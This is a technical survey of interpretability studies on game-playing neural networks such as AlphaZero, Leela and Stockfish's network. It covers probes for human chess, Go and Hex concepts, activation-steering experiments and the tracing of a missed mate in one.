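The usual way to separate a cause from something correlated with it is to change one and hold the other fixed. This is hard in chess because the rules tie concepts together. McGrath and colleagues use the example of a queen pinned to its own king, as when an enemy rook attacks the queen and the king stands behind the queen on the same line. To learn how the network responds to "the queen can be captured", a researcher would want to compare this position with one that differs only in that respect. But moving the queen off the line puts the king in check, removing the rook changes the material, and putting another piece between the rook and the queen changes both sides' mobility. Each alteration changes several concepts at once, and any of them could be responsible for a change in the network's output.

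The alternative is to leave the board alone and change the activations from which the probe reads the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that this tests whether the network uses the activations thought to encode the concept, not what would happen if the concept were false on the board. That makes it the right experiment for the question of use, but they did not run it, partly because it risked incoherent output.

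### Pushing the activations along a concept vector

Schut and colleagues did carry out such an experiment, which they call concept amplification. They took positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of puzzles for chess programs, grouped by theme. One theme, for example, is the knight outpost, a square where a knight is safe from enemy pawns. For each theme they found a concept vector v from labelled examples, and then moved the activations z of a layer in its direction before the remaining layers did their work. Leaving aside how the vector is scaled, the operation is

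z′ = z + βv

where β sets the strength of the push. If the later layers make no use of this direction, the push should do nothing helpful. If they use it as a representation of the theme, then a push of the right size should make the thematic move more likely, and the program should solve more of that theme's puzzles.

Schut and colleagues used 14 of the suite's 15 themes, with 100 positions for each. They found larger gains from concept vectors that more reliably distinguished their themes. This relationship is more informative than an improvement alone, because a push might help for some reason unrelated to the theme, such as making the network choose active moves more often. It is harder to see why that kind of effect would grow with how well the vector captures the theme.

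The results depend heavily on the strength of the push, β. On two themes used to choose β, the network solved about 59% of the puzzles at the best setting but only 40% at β = 2. This drop fits the warning about incoherent output. A failed intervention would also be hard to interpret, because the push may have been too strong or too weak.

The test has other limits. With 100 puzzles per theme and a success rate near 60%, the score for one theme has a standard error of about five percentage points, so small gains on individual themes could be due to chance. There are also only 14 themes, and they may differ in other ways that affect both how good the vector is and how much the score can improve.

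The puzzles also all reward the theme being tested. Steering the network towards "knight outpost" on puzzles about knight outposts is a bit like telling a student which chapter an exam question comes from. Showing that the direction represents the concept, rather than a crude preference for certain moves, would also require positions where the outpost looks tempting but is wrong. A network that had only become more likely to choose knight moves would do worse on those.

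Then there is the difference between a direction that can influence play and one that AlphaZero normally relies on. Amplification is evidence only for the former. To test reliance, a researcher would remove the concept from the activations by subtracting their component along v,

z′ = z − (z·v / ‖v‖²) v

and see whether the program got worse at that theme and not at others. Even then, the network might hold a second copy of the concept in another direction.

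Finally, the test covers only strategic themes defined by example positions, not the concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote as functions or took from Stockfish. It therefore does not show whether AlphaZero uses their direction for king safety or mate threats. Schut and colleagues used labelled concepts only to validate their method before looking for concepts without a human name. The result is encouraging for that purpose, since it shows that at least some vectors of this kind affect play.

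### Testing the same concepts in the network and in play

Another approach is to build positions that a player can win only by applying a concept, and to compare the network's play in them with the results of probes for the same concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) does this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling the hexagonal cells of a board. Black tries to build a chain from top to bottom, and White tries to build one from left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board, and one player always wins.

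They studied an agent that Andy Jones had trained with AlphaZero's method on a 9-by-9 board. Its network is small, with eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search is limited to 64 nodes. As Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a strong conventional program, although Black moves first and can always win with perfect play.

The team took nine concepts from guides for human players. Seven are patterns that help a player complete or block a connection. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell would join them. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. The other two concepts concern cells that are not worth filling. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead by replying correctly.

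The team generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. To make the comparison fair, they gave the boards without the pattern the same numbers of pieces as the boards with it, but placed the pieces that would have formed the pattern at random. They also ran a control that McGrath and colleagues did not use. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same fixed way and fitted new probes to the network's activations for these shuffled boards. Shuffling preserves all the information but destroys the neighbour relations that matter in Hex, so whatever the agent has learned about the game should no longer help. They then subtracted the accuracy on shuffled boards from the accuracy on real ones and called the difference selectivity. If a probe scored 95% on real boards and 65% on shuffled ones, its selectivity would be 30 points. This addresses the worry that the probe is learning to detect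 the pattern itself, rather than reading it from what the network has learned.

The tests of play used 100 boards built for each concept. On each board for the seven connection patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. The agent wins if it plays the moves that the concept calls for and loses otherwise. In the bridge test, for example, White fills one of the two cells and Black has to fill the other.

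The positions have to be this forcing because the agent's training rewards a win in fifty moves as much as a win in five. In one nearly won position, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. If it failed to complete a bridge in a position like that, nobody could tell whether it lacked the concept or was just taking a slower route to a win. No forced win is available for testing dead and captured cells, so the team let the agent play on against itself and counted a failure if it filled such a cell.

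They ran both kinds of test at 21 checkpoints. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connection patterns to win. The probes could detect the patterns with high selectivity when these were linked to the edges of the board, so that completing one would win the game, and with slightly lower selectivity when they stood unconnected in the middle of a game. The two ladder patterns, which run along the edge, were an exception. Their selectivity was low, since probes found them easily even on shuffled boards, perhaps because they can occur in so few places.

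The patterns that would win at once were most readable in the last layers, and the unconnected ones in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues guess that the winning patterns may feed directly into the choice of move, or may take more layers to compute because they depend on the whole board.

The order of events in training is perhaps the most useful result. The agent began to pass the tests of play before the probes began to improve, and the full agent with search improved before the policy head did. The paper concludes that the concepts first arise in the search, and that the network then learns them as it is trained to match the search's move probabilities. That seems right, but it also means that a pass by the full agent is weak evidence about the network. In a position where the wrong reply loses almost immediately, a short search will find the right one without any concept of a bridge.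 A pass by the policy head alone is stronger evidence, because it involves no search.

The results for dead and captured cells were different. Even at the end of training, the agent made pointless moves in 25% of the tests, and the probes for these concepts were also less successful. This could be a gap in the agent's knowledge, but a wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won, so training may have done little to reward learning these concepts. A concept can be provable and useful to people but make little difference to how well a very strong program plays.

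The agreement between the probes and the agent's play makes it more plausible that the network uses the connection patterns, but it does not establish a causal link. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that mistakes in recognising a pattern on a given board lead to mistakes in playing that board. They also concede that the agent could pass all seven tests with one general rule, interrupting the opponent's nearly finished chain. They respond that the pass rates differed between concepts, though they admit that the differences were small.

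### Which concepts have been shown to be used

| Human concepts | Can a probe read them? | Evidence that they affect play |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: check, capture of the queen, mate threat | Yes | None from these studies |
| Chess: material, mobility, king safety, threats, space | At least in part | They help to predict the value head's output, without any intervention |
| Chess: imbalance | In early layers only | Almost no weight in predicting the value head's output |
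| Chess: themes of the Strategic Test Suite | Yes, some better than others | Pushing along better concept vectors gives larger gains on puzzles |
| Hex: seven connection patterns | Yes, though the control weakens the result for ladders | The agent applies them when it must, but nobody has tied this to the activations |
| Hex: dead and captured cells | Less well | The agent still makes pointless moves in 25% of tests |

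Only the strategic themes have support from an intervention, and that evidence applies mainly to the themes as a group rather than to any single one. For the concepts in the first row, the lack of an intervention is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use them. It would be surprising if a program this strong made no use of check, and the probes for check and for capturing the queen are among the most successful. McGrath and colleagues think the early layers probably use imbalance as an intermediate step. Removing imbalance from an early layer and measuring the effect on the value head would test this directly.

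## Do human concepts hold up in other programs, deeper layers and stronger networks?

Researchers have found readable human concepts not only in AlphaZero and Leela but also in Go networks and in the small neural network that evaluates positions for Stockfish. But probes recover some concepts well from a network's early layers and poorly from its last ones, and one team has taken this as a sign that strong networks think in an alien way. The drop has simpler explanations. It is also little evidence about stronger networks, because it compares layers within a network rather than players of different strength.

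### Go terms from reviewers' comments

McGrath and colleagues could test only concepts that somebody had written as a program, and much of the vocabulary of Go is hard to define in code. Players use the word *sente*, for example, for a general state of influence or initiative. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein instead took their concepts from what people write about games.

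The team took its games and comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers commented on the games of weaker players until 2016. They used 9,524 games on full-size boards, with 458,182 comments that were typically about 14 words long. They recorded which of the 30 most common Go terms each comment contained, then did the same for 60 ordinary words as a control. They also wrote rules for four patterns that are easier to define. For instance, they defined a wall as four adjacent stones of one colour in a row.

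They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games and reached about 1900 Elo on a Go server. The other, ELF OpenGo, is a much stronger open-source program that learned by reinforcement, like AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that its output is higher for a random position whose comment contains the term than for a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

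| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repetitive capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Up | towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

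The Go terms were clearly more predictable than the control words, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy. On average, though, the terms reached only 0.68 and 0.70 in the two networks, while the four rule-based patterns reached 0.96 and 0.98. Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the comments. Reviewers sometimes mention things that did not happen in the game, and they often leave out an eye or an atari that both players can see. Even if a network represented eyes perfectly, a probe could not predict from it whether a reviewer would mention one.

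A high score can also have a simpler explanation than a learned Go concept. "Fuseki" means the opening, so the number of stones on the board largely predicts the word. One of the control words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. The 0.73 for "eye" is therefore probably better evidence of a Go concept than the 0.84 for "fuseki".

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all the words. This might mean that a network trained on other players' moves and one trained by reinforcement learn much the same concepts. But both sets of probes used the same comments, and a word that reviewers use inconsistently will be hard to predict from any network, which could also raise the correlation.

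### Stockfish's concepts in Stockfish's own network

Aðalsteinn Pálsson and Yngvi Björnsson studied a very different kind of network in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023). They used Stockfish 14.1, which could evaluate a position with either its handcrafted function or its neural network. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), reprints the study and adds later results.

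Stockfish's network is shallow and has no policy head. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, it is small enough for an ordinary processor to run it on every position in Stockfish's search, whereas Leela's far larger network evaluates many fewer positions. Unlike AlphaZero, the network introduced in Stockfish 12 also learned from human chess knowledge. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that it was trained to predict what the handcrafted function would return after a moderately deep search. A network trained this way probably has something in common with the handcrafted concepts.

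Even so, the overlap was only partial. On 100,000 positions, the best linear combination of the 13 handcrafted concepts predicted the network's evaluation with an r² of 0.497. The same method applied to the handcrafted function gave 0.999, as expected, because that function is essentially a sum of the concepts. The study measured each concept's contribution by estimating its Shapley value, the average gain in r² from adding that concept to the possible combinations of the others.

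| Concept | Stockfish's network | Handcrafted function |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (how hard the endgame is to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

(Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full combination. With the six concepts omitted here, the network's values add up to 0.75 rather than 0.50, so the ranking is safer than the exact figures.)

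The study then fitted linear probes to the network's input and to its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. The score for "winnable" more than quadrupled, while the score for space barely changed. Material was the most readable concept, and king safety and threats were among the least readable. The study did not probe deeper layers, because the network then compresses the information heavily and sends each position through one of eight sub-networks, depending on how many pieces remain.

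McGrath and colleagues had found that king safety helped to predict AlphaZero's evaluations. To see why it helped so little here, Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the network and the handcrafted function favoured opposite sides. The handcrafted function often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could immediately attack the king, and the network's evaluations were more realistic. They conclude that the network has its own, better way of evaluating king safety. This conclusion rests on a manual inspection of selected positions, but in this case the low score seems to reflect a different notion of king safety rather than its absence.

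Something similar may apply to threats in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues could accurately read specific threats from the network, but were much less accurate on Stockfish's combined threats score, which includes a programmer's judgement of how much each threat matters.

The positions also showed that Stockfish's network could recognise some tactics without search, including a knight fork (a move that attacks two pieces at once) and a pawn that promotes with check. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's knowledge of upcoming moves to the training of its policy head, which learns to match the search. Stockfish's network evidently learned such things without a policy head. It may still have learned them from search if, like the first version, it was trained on evaluations from a search.

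In a follow-up, Pálsson and Björnsson tested whether the readable concepts are also the important ones. They removed positions containing a concept, such as one side having an extra queen, from the training data, trained a new Stockfish network and measured how much playing strength it lost. Pálsson gives a correlation of 0.69 between a linear probe's accuracy and the loss in Elo, but he plots only six concepts, so a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The correlation rose to 0.83 when they subtracted the same probe's accuracy on the network trained without the concept. When they instead subtracted its accuracy on an untrained network, one of the baselines for AlphaZero, the correlation fell slightly from 0.69 to 0.64.

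### Concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later layers

Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance are easiest to read in an early layer of AlphaZero's trained network and much harder to read in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network may use the information in further calculations and then discard it, or may keep it in a non-linear form that a weighted sum can't recover. Either way, a researcher who examined only the last layer would miss concepts that the network had computed earlier.

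Other concepts, including mate threats and a simpler measure of material, become easier to read in deeper layers. Stockfish's material score includes terms for where pieces stand, so McGrath and colleagues also tested the difference in piece counts alone. The sparse probe could not read this difference well from the raw input, where it would need weights on many squares. After the network was trained, the probe could read it well from the network's layers, and it did better in deeper ones.

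So the later layers do contain material, in a form closer to a plain count than to Stockfish's score. Most people also think of material as a plain count. In this case at least, the fall in Stockfish's score does not mean that the network has moved away from human thinking.

Results from other games also suggest that networks don't drift uniformly away from human concepts in deeper layers. In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found that immediately winning patterns were clearest in the last layers and slower ones in the middle. They compare this split to the chess results, where check is clearest late in the network and imbalance early. In Go, the rule-based patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, but the terms from reviewers' comments were easiest to read in the later layers of both networks. If deeper layers became less human, the terms people use to discuss the game should have been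 the first to become harder to read.

### Six strategic themes in a chess transformer

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make the strongest claim about depth. They studied a DeepMind network that plays blitz at grandmaster level without search. It is a transformer, like most language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. Its input is the position written as a string of symbols, followed by a candidate move, and every layer has a separate list of 1,024 activations for each place in the string. The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations, whereas AlphaZero learned by self-play.

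The team chose six themes from the Strategic Test Suite, the puzzle collection in which Schut and colleagues had amplified concepts. To test whether the network recognised the themes in unfamiliar positions, they also collected 240 positions, 40 per theme, from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces before the game so that memorised openings don't help. Experts rated above 2200 labelled the positions.

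The team fitted three kinds of probe on standard positions, at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and then tested them on both kinds of position. The probes were a sparse concept vector, fitted so that positions with the theme score higher than positions without it; logistic regression, the usual probe for yes-or-no concepts; and a small neural network. The table gives the accuracy of the two linear methods in percent.

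| Theme | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 63.3 |
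| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |

Accuracy was highest in the early layers, at up to about 85%, and had typically dropped to 50–65% by layer 15, where guessing would score 50%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the early layers represent chess as people do and that the deeper layers become "alien" as they optimise for winning. The decline is probably real, because it appeared with all three kinds of probe, but this interpretation of it is much less certain.

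### Why the themes might fade

The two linear methods read the activations only at the position in the string that holds the candidate move. In an early layer, those activations probably encode little more than which move it is. The network chooses this move itself, and in a puzzle about advancing the g pawn, a strong network will often choose to advance it. A probe could then identify the theme from the move alone, even if the network represented nothing strategic.

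The differences between themes fit this explanation. Four of the six themes concern moves by a particular kind of piece, and the concept vectors reach 83–86% on them. They reach only 77–78% on open lines and centre control, which many different moves can serve. The other two kinds of probe show the same gap. Fitting the probes to the raw input and to an untrained network would show how much the move reveals about the theme, but Lomasov and colleagues report neither baseline.

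The network also produces its output at this same place in the string. By layer 15 of 18, the activations there have to become an evaluation of the move, which can leave out whether the move was good because of an outpost or an open file. We would therefore expect a low score if the late layers were preparing the output. Information about the theme might also survive at the other 78 places, which the linear probes did not read.

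It is harder to test whether the network uses a theme and then drops it. As in AlphaZero, each layer adds to the previous layer's activations, so later layers have to overwrite information or obscure it with other information. If the network does use a theme and then drop it, removing the theme from an early layer should damage the network's play, while removing it from a late layer should have little effect. Lomasov and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so we can't tell from their data whether the network used a theme and dropped it or never used it.

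The neural probe's accuracy also fell with depth, but its failure at layer 15 is only weak evidence against non-linear storage there. The probe can detect patterns that a weighted sum misses, and it reads every place in the string, so it should do at least about as well as the linear methods. On standard positions it reached only 57–67%, well below them, which suggests that the fitting went badly.

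The likely cause is the small amount of data. The suite has 100 positions per theme, and a fifth of them were held out for testing, so each probe had about 80 positive examples to fit at least 1,024 weights. The smallest training set for AlphaZero had more than 50,000 positions. The labels are also imprecise, since a puzzle filed under knight outposts may also contain an open file. A shortage of data can't explain the decline by itself, because the positions were the same at every layer. But it could exaggerate the decline if later layers spread the information over more activations, since the probe would then need more examples to find it.

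On present evidence, I think the most likely explanations are the move itself and the preparation of the output, because both follow from where the probes were applied. Even if neither were right, a low score for six human themes would not show that the late layers contain alien concepts, because they might contain other human concepts that nobody tested, such as "this move wins a piece".

The results for Chess960 have similar problems. Lomasov and colleagues put the drop in accuracy at 10–20% and attribute it to the network's reliance on memorised patterns. In their table, the drop from standard chess to Chess960 ranges from 1 to 12 percentage points and averages about 8. With 40 positions per theme, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly five points. Accuracy fell for all 18 combinations of theme and probe, so the effect is probably real, but it might come from the probes rather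 than the network. A probe fitted on standard positions can rely on features that merely accompany a theme in standard chess. It will then fail when those features change, even if the network represents the theme equally well in both games.

They also fitted probes on Chess960 positions alone. Logistic regression did worse on all six themes than when it was fitted on standard chess. They suggest that Chess960 is inherently harder for the network to interpret. A simpler explanation is that these probes had 32 positive examples instead of 80.

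### Training time, depth and size

Lomasov and colleagues describe their result as a network becoming less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers within one trained network, and never a weaker network with a stronger one. A network can gain strength through more training or greater size, and neither of these is the same as going deeper into a given network. (An intermediate layer can be made to choose moves, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* does with Leela, but the network itself plays only from its final output.)

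The evidence mostly suggests that human concepts become easier to read from a program's network as it trains. As AlphaZero improved, probes recovered many human concepts more accurately, and their accuracy for Stockfish's total score levelled off only at about 128,000 training steps. In Hex, probe accuracy in the best layer rose with the agent's rating. One exception is Stockfish's imbalance score, which became harder to read in AlphaZero's later layers after about 100,000 steps. Much of the improvement also comes while a program is still learning to play competently, so it is weaker evidence about what happens between expert and superhuman play.

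Few studies vary the size of the network. Lovering and colleagues repeated their main analyses on Hex agents of different shapes, all using the same amount of search.

| Layers | Neurons per layer | Games won as Black against MoHex |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 512 | 92% |
| 8 | 256 | 77% |
| 4 | 512 | 92% |
| 2 | 1,024 | 92% |

They report the same division between immediately winning and slower patterns in the two-layer and four-layer networks, although a two-layer network hardly has a middle. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one design. We can't tell from these agents whether it holds as networks grow stronger, because three of the four did equally well against MoHex and all are tiny compared with AlphaZero.

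The two Go networks differ much more in strength. The rule-based patterns and most of the Go terms were slightly easier to predict from ELF OpenGo, the stronger network, than from the imitation network. They should have been harder to predict if stronger play meant less human-like concepts. But the networks also differ in design, training method and input, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of strength. For instance, ELF OpenGo receives some of the game's history, which may be why "ko" is more predictable from it. The comparison therefore counts only mildly against the alien reading.

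A cleaner way to vary skill is to leave the network alone and change one of its inputs. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, did this with Maia-3, a network that imitates human players of whatever rating the user selects. It has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are components that pass information between squares. Litman removed one head at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the network's score for a given move changed. If m is the total effect of the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation is

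C = Σ(l × m) / Σm

If only the heads in layers 2 and 6 matter, and each layer changes the score by 1, the average depth is 4. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average rises to 5, even though layer 2's effect stays the same.

Litman began with forks that attack the king and queen together, using positions in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It increased at each of the 18 steps. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, but by less. The blunders became less probable as the rating rose, so the shift can't simply reflect growing confidence in a good move.

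For knight forks, the change resembled the example with layers 2 and 6. One early head contributed about the same amount at every rating, while the contribution of two later heads grew to 30% of the total effect at 2500. Litman compares the shift with evidence that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. But solutions to puzzles with mate in one, two and three moves shifted by similar amounts, which suggests that depth in layers has little to do with the number of moves calculated.

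The experiment covers only the attention heads, and it shows where computation affects the output, not whether a concept can be read there. The network's parameters stayed the same throughout. Even at the highest setting, it was imitating a stronger human player and was far weaker than a superhuman program. The main results come from a version with 23 million parameters, and early tests on versions with 5 million and 79 million suggest the same conclusions.

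Even with these limits, the result matters for comparing weak and strong networks. If a concept becomes readable at a different depth as networks get stronger, researchers who probe only one layer could conclude that it has disappeared when it has only moved. Tomlin and colleagues avoided this by taking each term's best score from any layer.

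## Can the network's calculation be followed, and does that expose its mistakes?

Researchers have followed parts of the calculation that takes Leela's network from a position to a move. They found that the network represents moves that come later in a line of play, and that it sometimes finds a winning move and then drops it. They mostly studied positions whose best move they already knew. Researchers found one of the most serious known weaknesses in superhuman game programs, a blind spot for ring-shaped groups in Go, by training an opponent to beat the program rather than by following its calculation.

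### Future moves in Leela's network

Players often choose a move for what it lets them do next. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Leela's network takes later moves into account even without tree search, or relies on rules of thumb about the current position.

Their network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Every layer has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. The policy head scores a move from the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The team guessed that the network might also store information about a later move in the activations of that move's squares.

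In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a smaller Leela network could solve, since these might need no look-ahead. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, which left about 22,500.

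Their first experiment used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a copy with one small change, such as an extra piece. Then they ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If this made the correct move much less probable, the original activations contained information the network needed. The team picked changes that strongly affected the full network's choice of move but hardly affected the smaller network's, so the test would target whatever the full network does beyond simple rules of thumb.

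They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. In layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move, averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%. In the knight puzzle, the altered square mattered most in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late ones.

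The information about the third move therefore has to get from one square to another. An attention head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, and each sets how much information passes between its pair. In one head in layer 12, the weight linking the third move's landing square to the first move's was often the largest. Setting that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million such weights in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

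Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. The team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they cut the links leading out of its landing square in the rook heads, so the network could not use them to compute what the rook would attack from there. Such cuts lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while the same cuts in heads for other pieces had little effect.

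Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land, given the first move's landing square. It reached 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

The first two experiments are better evidence than the probe is that the network uses this information, because they change its activations or links. But the puzzles were specially selected, and in 83% of them the second move lands on the same square as the first, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Only 47% of the original puzzles have this property, and the effects were weaker in puzzles without it. We therefore can't tell from these results how often the network looks ahead in an ordinary game.

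It is also unclear what "looking ahead" means here. The square h4 could matter because the network has worked through the line, or because it has learned a pattern in which a rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape. If it worked through the line one move at a time, patching the squares of the opponent's reply should have a comparable effect, but it did not. Jenner and colleagues, who do not claim to know the algorithm, suggest that the replies may be too obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move any worse.

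### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on the same network to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's landing square mattered in most kinds of five-move puzzle, but by very different amounts. The effect was strong when the opponent answered each of the player's first two moves by capturing the piece that had just moved. It was barely detectable when the player's last move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved.

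The head in layer 12 also seemed to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves. Whether it did so depended much more on how the landing squares were related than on how far ahead the moves were. This suggests that the network reuses a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance. The evidence is weakest for the seventh move, because a probe predicted its landing square with low accuracy, though better than on an untrained network. "Seven moves" here means four by the player and three by the opponent.

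Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play at a time. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of around half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more probable. So the network's choice between two moves seems to depend on what follows each, which is closer to what people mean by calculation.

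Even so, Cruz concludes that these experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. One test he proposes is to change the rules of chess slightly. A network that relies on memorised patterns should then make mistakes more often than one that calculates where the pieces can go.

### Splitting the network into readable features

These experiments test squares and links that researchers picked out in advance. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes one team's attempt to break down the whole calculation of the Leela network BT4. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the calculation hard to follow, so the team trained a more readable replacement for each part of the network.

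Each layer of BT4 has an attention module, made up of attention heads, followed by a feed-forward module, which transforms each square's activations separately. The replacement for a feed-forward module is called a transcoder. It takes the module's input x and computes

z = the 30 largest entries of W₁x + b₁, with all the others set to zero

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is a feature. A transcoder has 16,384 features, but only 30 can be active on any square, which tends to make each feature's meaning more specific. The replacement for an attention module works similarly and also shows which squares the information came from.

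Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored samples of features from 1 to 5 on how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of situation and how complex that situation seemed.

| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Ordinary neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The new features are clearly easier to understand than neurons. The attention features might have scored even higher if the players had seen where the information came from, which the team hid to keep the comparison blind. But there were only three raters, and the complexity scores suggest that many of the features represent fairly simple things.

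The team also checked some of its labels against explicit rules. One feature was active on the opponent's knights and nowhere else. The label "opponent's queen threatens checkmate" fitted another feature much less well. The rule detected no such threat in a third of the cases where this feature was active, and the feature was inactive for 90% of the threats the rule did detect. The network may divide these threats among several narrower features, in which case the label is too broad.

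To trace how the network chose a move, the team switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much the move's probability changed. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects, then measured how strongly each one affected the later ones. They linked two features if the earlier one changed the later one's activation by more than 10%. They made these changes in the original network, so the resulting moves came from BT4 itself rather than an imperfect copy.

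A position can have up to 57,600 active features (30 per square in each of 30 modules), and the 200 are about 0.3% of that maximum. The replacements also miss part of what the modules do. Each accounts for more than 60% of the variation in its module's output, so the worst could miss nearly 40%. The fit is poorest for attention in the middle layers.

Even so, the paths partly agree with the earlier work. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, the path for the knight move included features for the rook's attack from h4, and later features passed that information to g6. The network's two most probable moves in a position also relied on mostly different features, which overlapped by 7% on average. This fits Cruz's finding that the network handles alternative lines separately, although the policy head's design encourages this separation by scoring each move from the move's start and end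 squares.

### A missed mate in one

The team's main example is a position where White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives a higher probability, 35.8%, to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn, and 26.1% to exchanging queens on d7. Such mistakes are rare, since BT4 solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

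The mate works for two reasons. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending that square. The traced path contains both facts. Three attention features represent the bishop's control from d3 to h7, and cutting this link in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting the features at twice their normal strength lowered it to 0.7%, but this goes beyond removing them and may have disturbed other things. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends. It was active on g7 but not on h7, and when the team copied it to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

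So far this explains why the network gives the mate some probability, but not why it gives another move a higher one. To find out, the team looked at White's pawn on g2, which protects the queen on h3 and plays no part in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but switching off the early feature that marks it raised the probability to 90.6%.

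The team attributes this to the network overrating its defensive security. With the pawn on g2, the queen on h3 seems safe and nothing seems urgent, but without the pawn the queen seems unprotected, so the network favours moving it.

This can be only a small part of the explanation. If the network had simply become more likely to move the queen, the probability of the queen exchange should have risen too, but it fell from 26.1% to less than 1%. The team also pushed directly against the feature that is supposed to connect the pawn with the queen's safety. This raised the probability of the mate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 62 for switching off the pawn feature. The tracing found one feature that has a large influence on the mistake and would have been hard to guess from the board, but how it produces the mistake is still mostly unknown.

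### Solutions that the output drops

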